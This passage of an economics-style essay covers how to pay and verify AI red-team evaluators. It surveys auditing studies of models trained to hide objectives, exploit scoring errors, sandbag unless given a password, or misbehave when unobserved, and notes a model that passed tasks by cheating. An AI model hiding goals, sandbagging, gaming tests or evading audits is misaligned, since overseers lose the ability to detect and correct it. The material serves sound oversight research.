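| Gujarat plants | Choice of auditor and fee | Repeat the measurement within days |
| Corporate bonds | Fee | Wait years for defaults |
| New York garages | Choice of garage, at a fixed price | Retest the car |
| Drug trials | Funding, and often publication | Run another trial |

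The Gujarat experiment has the strongest design, but its auditors' task was quite unlike red-teaming. A pollution reading has a standard method and a right answer, so if an auditor consistently reports less pollution than the back-checker, something is wrong with the auditor. Two honest red-teamers can easily get different results, because neither has a list of the flaws to look for. Suppose an evaluator who searches properly has an even chance of finding a particular flaw. An evaluator who does no work will always miss it, which is only twice as often. If a second evaluator finds the flaw after the first reported nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the first did no work. Regulators would need other checks, such as planted flaws, to get evidence comparable to a back-check.

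Gujarat's auditors also invented readings. The nearest equivalent in red-teaming is a clean report based on little searching, so the experiment is most informative about clean reports, the kind a developer would want to show a regulator.

Bond ratings are more like an overall judgement that a model is safe enough to release, because they involve discretion and nobody can check them quickly. The evidence of a modest upward shift in ratings where the client had most to gain probably applies best to this kind of judgement. Garages are more like evaluators who run a fixed test. Competition had no visible effect where the test was hard to manipulate, which is a point in favour of standard benchmarks over open-ended search when the client chooses the evaluator. However, a benchmark covers only the flaws its designers thought of.

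Drug trials are the closest comparison in one respect, because a developer who pays for several evaluations may also be able to keep some of them private. Registering each evaluation before it starts would at least let readers count the ones that were never published. But a trial also registers one main outcome in advance, and red-teamers can't do the same because they are searching for failures they don't yet know about.

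The markets also differ in size. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and there were hundreds of plants, so a firm that lost one client could look for another. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. An evaluator that depends on them for income or access could lose much of its work by offending one of them, so the pressure to be lenient might be stronger than in any of these studies. But with so few evaluations, each report may attract more attention, which would strengthen the reputation argument.

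Random assignment would be harder to apply to AI than to factories. Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive evaluators to invent better tests. That loss mattered little in Gujarat, where auditors only had to take established measurements, but red-teaming depends on new methods. Random assignment could also give a biological evaluation to an evaluator who knows only cybersecurity. A regulator could reduce this risk by drawing at random from a pool of evaluators with the right skills, if enough existed. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about the client, as evaluators of a complex AI system very likely would.

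## How to pay for search that cannot be observed

In Gujarat, the researchers could tie auditors' pay to accuracy because a second team measured the same pollutants at the same places. A developer who hires a red-teamer usually has only the red-teamer's report and invoice to judge the work by.

*Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987) was among the first economics papers to study how to pay an expert whose work the client cannot watch and who has no personal stake in the decision. The pay must therefore lead the expert both to learn something and to use it honestly. Paying an evaluator for each hour of logged testing gives them a reason to test, but no reason to report the results truthfully. If they are instead paid for each warning, with no proof required, they can issue warnings without testing.

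Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, explains that paying an expert differs from paying a worker because a worker's effort goes directly into the product, while an expert's effort only produces information. That information arrives before anyone sees how the decision turns out, and the expert can then choose what to do with it.

### Flat fees and bounties

Suppose a proper search costs the evaluator 10 and the developer cannot tell whether it took place. With a flat fee of 50, the evaluator keeps 40 if it searches and 50 if it only pretends to. With a flat fee of 500, it keeps 490 or 500, so pretending still earns it 10 more. A higher flat fee attracts more applicants, but it gives an evaluator who cares only about money no reason to search.

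Reputation may motivate an evaluator to search when the fee does not, but Zermeño Vallés finds that it also distorts advice. In his model, some experts are charlatans, and the client judges experts by their reports and by how decisions turn out. Experts who worry about their reputation give less precise information, and the client too rarely sticks with the decision it would have made without advice.

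Suppose the developer instead pays a bounty for proof of a flaw, and the search, which costs 10, has a 0.8 chance of finding a flaw if one exists. An evaluator who puts the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent expects to earn the bounty with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the bounty must be at least 10/0.16 = 62.5 to make the search worthwhile. The minimum is 250 for an evaluator who puts the chance at 5 per cent, and 25 for one who puts it at 50 per cent. If the developer offers 100, the evaluator who puts the chance at 5 per cent does not search, even if there is a flaw.

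Bounties thus give pessimistic evaluators a reason to search harder that is separate from Che and Kartik's persuasion motive, because it applies even to evaluators who don't care what the developer does with the finding.

They also make pessimists cheap to hire. A developer who puts the chance of a flaw at 5 per cent expects to pay the pessimist 0.05 × 0.8 × 25 = 1 for a search that costs the pessimist 10. The pessimist expects to earn 10. If the developer is right, the pessimist loses 9 per search on average and will probably give up eventually. A regulator who puts the chance at 50 per cent, but can find only an optimist who puts it at 5 per cent, has to offer 250 for finding a flaw and expects to pay 100 for the same work.

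Each failed search also makes an evaluator less pessimistic. After one failure, the evaluator who began at 50 per cent puts the chance of a flaw at about 17 per cent. If a second search would again have a 0.8 chance of finding a flaw that exists, the bounty must rise from 25 to 75 to make it worthwhile. A developer who wants several rounds of searching must either raise the bounty after each failure or start with a higher bounty than the first round needs.

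Differences in skill affect who takes up a bounty in the same way as differences in belief. An evaluator who puts the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent, but would find it only 40 per cent of the time, needs a bounty of 125. So does a better searcher who puts the chance at 10 per cent. The developer therefore cannot tell whether evaluators take part because they think a flaw is likely or because they are good at finding flaws.

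### Paying for an accurate probability

A scoring rule pays an evaluator according to how close a stated probability comes to the truth. In one common version, the evaluator states the chance that the system has a serious flaw. The truth counts as 1 if it has one and 0 if it does not, and the evaluator earns

100 × (1 − error²)

where the error is the distance between the stated probability and the truth.

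An evaluator who believes the chance of a flaw is 20 per cent and says so earns 36 if there is a flaw and 96 if there is none, for an average of 84. Stating 0 per cent would earn 80 on average, and stating 50 per cent would earn 75. Whatever the evaluator believes, stating that belief earns the most on average.

The rule also rewards search. If this evaluator searches and proves a flaw, they can state 100 per cent and earn 100. If they find nothing, they lower their estimate to about 5 per cent and expect to earn about 95.5. Searching therefore raises their expected earnings from 84 to 96.2, a gain of 12.2, which exceeds the cost of the search. Unlike a bounty, the rule pays almost as much for a well-founded clean report as for a discovery.

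The table shows the minimum payment of each type that makes the same search worth its cost of 10. For the scoring rule, this is the amount that replaces the 100 in the formula.

| Evaluator's prior chance of a flaw | Bounty needed | Scoring-rule payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 266 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 82 |
| 50% | 25 | 60 |
| 95% | 13 | 1,263 |

Bounties and scoring rules suit different evaluators. An evaluator who is 95 per cent sure there is a flaw needs the smallest bounty to search, but under a scoring rule can state 95 per cent and expect a good score without doing any work. A scoring rule motivates an unsure evaluator most. A decision maker who wants proof of a flaw should therefore prefer a bounty and the most pessimistic competent searchers. For a decision maker who wants a trustworthy probability, a scoring rule and an undecided evaluator make more sense.

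### What a contract can achieve when the truth comes out

The scoring rule above pays more than it needs to. An evaluator who sees a 20 per cent chance of a flaw expects to earn 96 for a search that costs 10, and would expect 84 without searching. The developer can reduce every payment by 86.2 without changing which report or how much effort is best for the evaluator. The evaluator's expected payment is then 10, which just covers the search. Usually the evaluator receives about 14, but about one time in 25 a flaw turns up after a clean report and the evaluator owes the developer 77.

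Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Buying Opinions*, prove a much more general version of this. In their model, the expert can learn about a question in any way, at a cost that grows with how much the expert expects to learn. The client sees neither the study nor its results and receives only the expert's opinion, without proof. Even so, for any feasible study that stops short of certainty, the client can write a contract under which the expert chooses exactly that study and reports the outcome honestly.

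They treat the contract as a decision problem. Each possible report is a bet whose payment depends on the truth, and the expert studies to choose the best bet. The client starts with the study it wants and works out which bets would make that study worthwhile for the expert. The choice of study fixes the difference between the payments for any two reports in each state of the world, so the client can choose only the general level of pay in each state.

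If the expert is indifferent to risk and can owe the client money, the client pays no more than it would if it could watch the expert work. This holds even if the expert is free to leave after studying. But if payments cannot fall below zero, the client often has to pay more, unless it asks for little learning or the expert already expects good pay for taking part. A risk-averse expert also costs more, because the client can only motivate learning by making the expert's income uncertain.

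The earlier example shows how much a ban on penalties can add to the price. Suppose the evaluator who sees a 20 per cent chance of a flaw only has to declare the system flawed or clean, without evidence. Paying 62.5 for a correct "flawed" verdict would not produce an honest search, because the evaluator could always declare the system flawed and expect 12.5 with no work. The developer must also pay 15.6 for a correct "clean" verdict. The evaluator then expects to be paid 22.5, more than double the cost of the search. If the evaluator must show hard evidence of a flaw, the 62.5 bounty alone is enough, so reproducible transcripts are valuable to whoever is paying.

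Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that client and expert share a prior, and the payments in this example can fail to motivate a search if their priors differ. Under the same contract, an evaluator whose prior is 5 per cent would expect 14.8 from declaring the system clean without looking, and 7.3 from searching, after the cost of the search. A developer who sets the pay without knowing the evaluator's prior may therefore get an honest search from some evaluators but a guess from others.

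A penalty may also fail to exclude evaluators who don't intend to search. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) studies contracts that combine a lump sum with a penalty and are meant to deter charlatans. Suppose a developer pays 20 and takes back 200 if a flaw surfaces after a clean report. An evaluator who puts the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent expects to lose 20 without searching and gain 2 by searching, so they would accept only if they intended to search. An evaluator who puts it at 5 per cent expects to gain 10 without searching and only 8 by searching, so they would accept the contract and not search.

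### When the truth stays hidden

All these contracts depend on someone eventually learning whether the system was flawed. Whitmeyer and Zhang admit that this assumption is hard to justify in practice, and that a client with no other source of information cannot get the expert to study at all. A flaw in an AI system may surface after release, but if none does, there is never a point at which everyone knows the system had none.

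Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, shows that a client can base payment on an imperfect check instead of the truth. If the check gives even slight information about every possible state, the client can still induce any feasible study, although the cost can grow without limit as the check gets worse. Suppose, in the example where the evaluator declares the system flawed or clean, that the developer pays only if a later check agrees with the verdict.

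| How often the later check is right | Pay the evaluator expects |
|---|---|
| Always | 22.5 |
| 70% of the time | 56 |
| 60% of the time | 106 |

The search still costs the evaluator 10 in each row. Better checks can therefore save a developer a lot of money even if the checks themselves catch no additional flaws.

The decision can also affect what anyone learns later, because a developer that delays a model does not find out how its release would have gone. Zermeño Vallés analyses a similar case, in which an expert advises on a project and nobody can tell whether a cancelled project would have succeeded. Under the best contract for motivating the expert, the project goes ahead more often than the evidence justifies, because the client can reward a correct judgement only if the project goes ahead. Doing this with a dangerous model would be reckless, and the developer would do better to pay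 for further tests before release.

Some clients who can't observe the search pay based on the decision they make afterward. Whitmeyer and Zhang mention baseball scouts, who receive bonuses when a player they recommended makes it to a team. Such contracts may be unable to induce some kinds of study, and the client may distort its decisions to save on bonuses. For example, a developer that pays red-teamers for every flaw it agrees to fix has a reason to call some flaws harmless.

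### When the developer does not know the evaluator's options

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the evaluator has one search available, what it costs and how often it works. But real red-teamers have methods their clients have never heard of. Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* describes contracts that guarantee the client some payoff even when the client doesn't know all the methods available.

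In his basic example, which concerns ordinary output, the client knows that an agent can produce output worth 90 at a cost of 10, but the agent may have other options. If the client pays one third of the output, the known option leaves the agent with 30 − 10 = 20. The agent will choose another option only if it leaves them with at least as much, so their expected pay is at least 20 whatever they choose. The client keeps twice what the agent is paid, and can therefore expect at least 40. No contract based on output guarantees the client more than the best contract that pays a fixed share.

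*Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) extends the idea to experts. Under quite general conditions, the contract with the best guarantee asks the expert to choose from a limited set of the client's possible decisions. The expert receives a share of what the chosen decision would earn, sometimes with an adjustment that depends on the truth. The client can still make a different decision. Limiting the set lets the client pay less on average while keeping every payment at zero or above.

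This result also assumes that the truth becomes known and that the client judges each contract by its worst case. A developer with good information about its evaluators might do better with a contract designed for those evaluators.

Differences in prior belief cause another problem if the evaluator chooses between release and delay. An evaluator who shares in the value of the decision has a reason to treat it as their own. As with a veto, the earlier pessimist at 40 per cent would choose delay without searching, because a search with a 0.8 chance of success could not change that choice. Under a bounty, the same person would search if the payment were above about 31.

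The share also depends on whose gains and losses the contract includes. If a flaw mainly harms outsiders, an evaluator with a share of the developer's profit has little reason to look for it.

### When the decision maker can only accept or reject

A regulator often cannot vary an evaluator's pay with the quality of the report, but it can decide what to accept. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study how much a client loses when this is its only control. In their main model, the agent examines a fixed number of options and proposes one, and the client never sees the rest. The agent's preferences may be quite different from the client's.

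The client can announce a minimum quality and reject anything below it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a well-chosen minimum gives the client, on average, at least half of what it would have obtained by examining the same number of options itself. If an option's quality for the client is unrelated to its value for the agent, and ties in quality have zero probability, the guarantee rises to about 63 per cent.

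For example, an evaluator might examine ten flaws whose severity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and report the one that will attract the most publicity. If publicity is unrelated to severity, the reported flaw has an expected severity of 0.5. A developer who examined all ten itself could pick the most severe, which would average 0.91. If the developer instead relies on the evaluator but accepts only flaws of at least 0.7, and gives a rejected report a value of zero, it can expect 0.83.

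An acceptance rule can limit the damage from an evaluator's different interests even if the client does not know what those interests are, but in the main model the client must know how many options the evaluator examined. If the evaluator had looked at only two flaws, the same minimum would bring an average of 0.43, which is worse than having no minimum. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider agents who incur a cost to investigate each option, and find that a more complicated rule again secures half, provided the client knows the costs and the chances of success in advance.

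### What goes wrong when developers pay for each finding

A developer needs less information to run a bounty than to use these contracts, because it only has to verify the findings submitted. Bounties still direct effort towards whatever earns the most money for the least work.

An evaluator might earn 20 an hour by finding new wordings for a known attack. If searching for a new kind of attack takes 100 hours and succeeds half the time, a success must pay 4,000 for the evaluator to earn as much on average. A developer who pays the same for every valid report will therefore get many variations on the same flaw.

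A uniform bounty can also fail to motivate search for rare flaws. An evaluator who sees a 20 per cent chance of a privacy flaw and a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that helps build a biological weapon needs a bounty of 62.5 to search for the first and 1,250 to search for the second. A uniform bounty of 100 would therefore produce no search for the second flaw, even though it could do thousands of times more damage. Bounties that rise with severity can correct this, but they give evaluators a reason to exaggerate severity and developers a reason to understate it. An independent judge who rates severity by criteria published in advance would reduce both incentives.

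If the developer pays everyone who reports the same flaw, friends can share one discovery and each collect the bounty. If it pays only the first to report, each evaluator is less likely to be paid. For example, if two evaluators search the same place, each believing there is a 20 per cent chance it contains a flaw, and each is equally likely to finish first, the bounty must rise from 62.5 to about 104 to motivate both.

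An advantage of paying only the first finder is that it encourages evaluators to spread out. Suppose a flaw, if it exists, is 60 per cent likely to be in area 1 and 40 per cent likely to be in area 2, and a rival is already searching area 1. A second evaluator would have about a 29 per cent chance of earning the bounty in area 1 and a 32 per cent chance in area 2, so area 2 is the better choice. The developer therefore has less coordinating to do, as long as evaluators can guess where their rivals are looking.

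An evaluator paid only by bounty earns no money from a careful search that finds no problems. If each search has a true 16 per cent chance of success, about one diligent evaluator in six would spend 100 on ten separate searches and earn nothing. People who cannot afford such losses will look for other work. The developer may also learn little from failed searches, because bounty hunters have no reason to write them up.

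Paying for clean reports as well weakens the evaluator's reason to search. Suppose the developer pays 50 for a clean report if no flaw surfaces within a year, and half of missed flaws do surface in that time. An evaluator who puts the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent could expect 45 for submitting a clean report without searching. To make the search worthwhile again, the developer has to raise the bounty from 62.5 to 87.5, or to 112.5 if missed flaws never surface. A developer that pays for clean reports therefore needs either some way to check them or much larger bounties.

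### How one safety case would pay its red team

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer measures how long red-teamers take to get around its safeguards and uses that time to estimate how much protection the safeguards give. If the red-teamers don't try hard, the safeguards will look stronger than they are, so the argument includes an explicit claim that the red team has good incentives.

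The developer hires contractors for their proven skill at evading safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk as much as they can. It also runs a public bounty programme that pays participants only for getting the model to fulfil harmful requests from a prepared set.

Several details address the faults of simple bounties. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with the answer of a model without safeguards, so a technically successful attack that produces a useless answer earns little. The developer also penalizes red-teamers when the system would have banned their account, which encourages them to avoid detection as a real attacker would. They may use any resources available to a novice, assumed in the safety case to have less than $30,000, and may buy attacks that others have found.

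According to Clymer and colleagues, a recent Anthropic bounty programme let red-teamers submit answers repeatedly without a penalty but made them wait five minutes between attempts, which made guessing less profitable. They also describe a more realistic version with a heavy penalty for each wrong submission, since a real attacker would lose time by acting on false information.

The safety case excludes red-teamers who own shares in the developer or would gain substantially from the model's release. If an employee owns shares worth 50,000 and a delay would lower their value by 1 per cent, reporting a flaw that causes the delay loses the employee 500, which a bounty of 62.5 would not offset. Excluding shareholders removes this conflict of interest, but not an outside contractor's hope of being rehired.

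The developer also drops contractors who perform much worse than the others, to keep the rest from getting bored or complacent. This gives contractors on a flat wage a reason to search, because they can lose that wage if they are lazy. However, the developer might also drop diligent contractors who had bad luck or chose an area where flaws are rare. It would be safer to judge contractors over many searches and to compare only those working on similar areas.

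Another limitation is that the bonus gives contractors a strong reason to fulfil the prepared requests but no reason to report a danger that those requests don't cover. A developer could add a separate bounty for such discoveries, though it could not specify in advance exactly what would count.

### Whether pay should ever depend on findings

A common rule in auditing is that pay must never depend on findings. The case for this rule is strongest when the payment rewards good news, because such a bonus reduces both effort and disclosure. If a developer offers 100 for a clean report, an evaluator who has proof of a flaw loses 100 by disclosing it, and one who has not searched can still collect it.

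Read literally, the rule also bans bounties, scoring rules and the bonuses in the safety case, and it would arguably have banned accuracy pay in Gujarat. That would leave only fixed pay, which gives an evaluator who cares only about money no reason to search unless the developer can detect and punish idleness.

Supporters of the literal rule could reply that it is easy to enforce, because an outsider can confirm that a fee is fixed without understanding the evaluation. A complicated accuracy bonus might hide a reward for leniency. A bounty also gives the evaluator an interest in alarming results, which matters a great deal when the evaluator gives an overall opinion on whether a model is too dangerous to release, but little when others can reproduce the transcript.

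These are good reasons to apply the literal rule to people who make overall judgements and exempt those who look for reproducible flaws. A developer or regulator could pay bounties to the searchers and a fixed fee to a separate panel that weighs their findings. For everyone else, it might be enough to require that a clean report never earn more than a reproducible serious flaw. The scoring rule above meets this requirement, because a proven flaw earns 100 and a correct clean report earns slightly less.

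Neither version works if it covers only the written contract. Suppose an evaluator earns a fixed fee of 100 a year, and the developer renews the contract 90 per cent of the time after a clean report but 60 per cent after a serious finding. Reporting a serious flaw then costs the evaluator 30 in expected income the next year.

The prospect of future work can distort reports even when the client has no wish for good news. In Shen (2025), *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, a client consults several experts and then hires one of them to carry out the recommendation. If the client is overconfident about its own information, the experts are tempted to recommend what they think it already believes. Consulting more experts reduces this temptation, and consulting enough of them removes it. A developer who plans to give one of its evaluators a large follow-on contract could consult many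 evaluators before choosing, or remove the temptation by awarding the contract before anyone reports.

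## How to check that an evaluator searched

The decision maker has only the report until someone learns whether the system was flawed. A report of no flaws reads the same whether the evaluator searched for forty hours or not at all.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a serious flaw at 20 per cent, and a proper search would find and report such a flaw 80 per cent of the time. A clean report then arises either because the search missed a real flaw (0.2 × 0.2) or because there was none (0.8). The chance that a flaw exists after a clean report is

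0.04 / (0.04 + 0.8) ≈ 5 per cent

If the evaluator searches in only half of its engagements and the regulator cannot tell which, the chance of detecting a flaw drops to 40 per cent, and a clean report lowers the chance that a flaw exists only to about 13 per cent. A regulator who wants that chance below 10 per cent before allowing a release must be at least 69 per cent sure that the evaluator searched.

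A single clean report is almost no help in judging whether the evaluator searched. An evaluator who searches would return a clean report 84 per cent of the time, and an idle one always would. A regulator who thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate that the evaluator searched only from 50 to 46 per cent. After ten clean reports on ten such systems, the chance that this evaluator ever searches falls to about 15 per cent. A long run of clean reports is a reason for suspicion, unless the systems were safer than the regulator thought.

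A diligent evaluator may also find nothing because the model behaves well when tested, and no check on the evaluator's effort would reveal this. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) argue in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that a capable model with harmful goals could recognise an audit and pass it.

### Planting flaws and counting them

A developer can estimate how many flaws an evaluator missed by planting some of its own. Suppose it plants ten, and the evaluator, who does not know which flaws were planted, reports six of them along with 12 real ones. If the evaluator finds real flaws at the same 60 per cent rate, the system had 12 / 0.6 = 20 real flaws, and eight are still hidden. This is the capture-recapture calculation, with the planted flaws replacing the first evaluator's findings.

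Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate. If the evaluator finds six of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is 26 to 88 per cent, which would put the number of real flaws between 14 and 46. If the evaluator found 60 of 100 planted flaws, the estimated number of real flaws would narrow to between 17 and 24.

The method also assumes that planted and real flaws are equally hard to find, and planting more flaws does not make this true. If the evaluator finds 60 per cent of the planted flaws but only 30 per cent of the real ones, the 12 real finds imply 40 real flaws, with 28 still hidden instead of the estimated eight. Underestimating the hidden flaws is probably the more common error, because developers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and evaluators are likely to have thought of them too. If the planted flaws are unusually obscure, the developer will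 overestimate how many real flaws remain.

Planted flaws are much better at exposing evaluators who did nothing than those who searched half-heartedly. If diligent evaluators have a 60 per cent chance of finding each of five planted flaws, and the chances are independent, they will miss all five only 1 per cent of the time. Evaluators who stop after an hour and have a 20 per cent chance of finding each flaw will still find at least one about two-thirds of the time.

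Anyone who plants a flaw in a model to test an evaluator must first confirm that the flaw is there. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to test an auditing method on 13 models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Only seven clearly showed the planted behaviour by the criteria they had set in advance. An evaluator who found the behaviour in all seven would have scored 54 per cent if marked against all 13.

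### Paying the evaluator to find what the client hid

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) shows how such tests can motivate a search as well as measure it. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. Neither a flat wage nor a bonus for each mismatch he reports without proof gives Bob a reason to count the money, just as neither gives an evaluator a reason to search.

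Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

In a red-teaming version, a search costs the evaluator 10 and always finds a planted flaw, and the client plants one in one in ten engagements. The client pays 100 for reporting a planted flaw and 11.1 for a clean report when it planted nothing. An evaluator who searches expects to earn 10 from finding planted flaws and 10 from clean reports, which leaves 10 after the cost of searching. An evaluator who never searches also expects 10, whether they always submit a clean report or always claim to have found a planted flaw. If the client raises both payments slightly, searching becomes the best choice. Planting flaws less often is less work for the client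 but requires a larger payment for each one found, about 1,000 if the client plants a flaw in one engagement in a hundred.

Rahman cites three real uses of this idea. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers, and Amazon's crowdwork service mixes images of known quality into the work.

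Ann's deal would be dangerous in red-teaming if copied exactly, because Bob would lose his wage by reporting a real theft from the till on a night when Ann took nothing. A client should therefore pay at least as much for a real flaw as for a planted one. If the client also requires hard evidence, it can drop the payment for clean reports and offer the same bounty for any proven flaw, real or planted.

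Such a bounty largely removes the effect of the evaluator's prior. In the earlier example, the bounty needed rose from 25 for a pessimist to 250 for an optimist. If the client credibly announces that it plants a flaw in half of its engagements, and a search finds the planted flaw 80 per cent of the time, a bounty of 25 covers the cost of searching even for an evaluator who is certain that the system has no flaws of its own. The client also no longer has to wait to learn whether the system was flawed, because it knows what it planted.

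The scheme fails if the parties collude. Rahman acknowledges that a worker who knows about the secret test could tell the monitor. In red-teaming, the engineer who planted the flaw could tell the evaluator. Rahman also shows that the person under inspection should not run the tests. When a regulator relies on the report, the regulator or a third party should choose the planted flaws, because a developer could pick easy ones to make a weak search look thorough.

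### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The best-known trial of this kind in AI is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the result is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

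People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can play it repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to these successes. The figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used the game to develop them. Another agent, built to look broadly for bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

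Human experts did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. A sandbagging model performs below its true ability in a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that did better only if the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove they had the ability. The other three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

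A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, prompting the models and measuring their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three decoys for sandbaggers. The team then received another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the one the team had missed. But training sometimes improved the decoys too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

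These researchers evidently worked hard, so their result shows that a miss doesn't prove an evaluator was idle. The decoys also measured how often an evaluator raises a false alarm, which planted flaws alone cannot measure. A client who tests only for misses, without demanding hard evidence, rewards evaluators who call everything suspicious.

AuditBench has far more trials. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in copies of one language model. They varied how they planted each behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

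The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58 per cent with the best additional tool, in which a second model wrote varied openings for the target model to continue. How the researchers had trained the target mattered about as much. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

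The next table shows what a clean report would mean, starting from the regulator's 20 per cent, if real flaws were as hard to find as the planted ones. The table leaves out false alarms. The AuditBench agent never filed a clean report, because it always had to guess.

| Search | Planted behaviours found | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Four human teams, hidden objective | 75% | 6% |
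| Broad red-teaming agent | 70% | 7% |
| AuditBench agent, best tool | 58% | 10% |
| Many agents, hidden objective | 42% | 13% |
| AuditBench agent, conversation only | 35.5% | 14% |
| AuditBench agent, hardest models | 22.2% | 16% |
| One agent, hidden objective | 13% | 18% |

An evaluator with the last agent's detection rate could work diligently and still leave the regulator almost where it started.

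One comparison in AuditBench is relevant to prior belief. Petri is an automated tool that holds many test conversations with a model and summarises the worst. Some of the agents could read its summaries, which came mostly from scenarios about sabotage. These agents found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only converse with the model. But they found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the others. Agents that read the summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised.

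The agents had the same skill and budget, and no payer to please. They read different material, and that changed which behaviours they found. This is close to the briefing experiment proposed earlier, but the summaries also contained real evidence about each model, so they did more than change the agents' expectations.

Two later studies found that a different kind of access can reveal behaviour that more conversation with the model does not. In one, Prasanna and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to ordinary questions. The imitation picked up the hidden behaviour but less of the tendency to conceal it. An automated auditor that read three answers to direct questions identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78 per cent of the time for the imitations and 38 per cent for the originals. The gains were much smaller when the imitation started from a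 different base model, or when the original had been given the stronger version of the training not to confess.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They tried ten known attacks, with 100 answers to each, and could not tell these models from harmless ones. They then retrained 5 per cent of each model's adjustable parameters on examples that showed the bad behaviour openly. The models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the harmless ones. An auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour to prepare the examples, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

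### What logs, plans and repeat tests establish

Planting a flaw in a large model takes work, so most clients will also rely on easier checks. A log of hours shows only that time passed. A full log of attempts is better because a reader can calculate what the attempts rule out. For example, 3,000 suitable attempts would catch the earlier once-in-1,000 flaw about 95 per cent of the time. Trivial prompts don't count as suitable, and an evaluator can have a script submit thousands of them overnight.

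OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the number of turns, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and retries, along with the time and cost. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but its examples support the advice. When the UK institute raised the budget in a cybersecurity evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A report based on the smaller budget would have understated the danger, even if the evaluator had worked honestly.

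Reading the logs can change an evaluation's result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about six hours after its reviewers found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by cheating. Reading logs can also reveal what an evaluator neglected. In two thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered a particular useful tool, the agent never used it.

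A test plan written in advance prevents an evaluator from quietly dropping an area or redefining success afterwards. Taylor and colleagues' game set its winning rule in advance, requiring investigators to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and each decoy no more than 50 per cent. But planning every test would turn an adaptive search into a benchmark. A sensible compromise is to fix the areas, the minimum effort in each and the standard for a serious flaw, and let the evaluator decide how to use the remaining hours.

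Publishing the method lets outsiders judge whether it could have found anything. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) announced the open release of the tool after a trial on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, and anyone can now rerun it. But developers can prepare for a published test, so OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks. Evaluators could deposit the exact prompts with a third party and publish them after the model is released.

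One way for a second evaluator to repeat the work is to rerun a sample of the logged attempts, which tests whether the log is genuine. Models vary their answers, so the results will not match exactly, but if the log shows no harmful answers in 1,000 attempts and rerunning 100 of them produces ten, something is badly wrong. Rerunning attempts is the nearest equivalent to the back-checks in Gujarat.

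Repeating the search from scratch tests whether flaws remain, but it reveals little about the first evaluator's effort, as the comparison with Gujarat suggested. On one group of AuditBench models, the agent that could only converse with the model identified a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs, so a second run that found the bias would not have shown that the first was careless. At that agent's average success rate of 35.5 per cent, an evaluator would have to miss seven different behaviours before idleness became 20 times as likely an explanation as bad luck.

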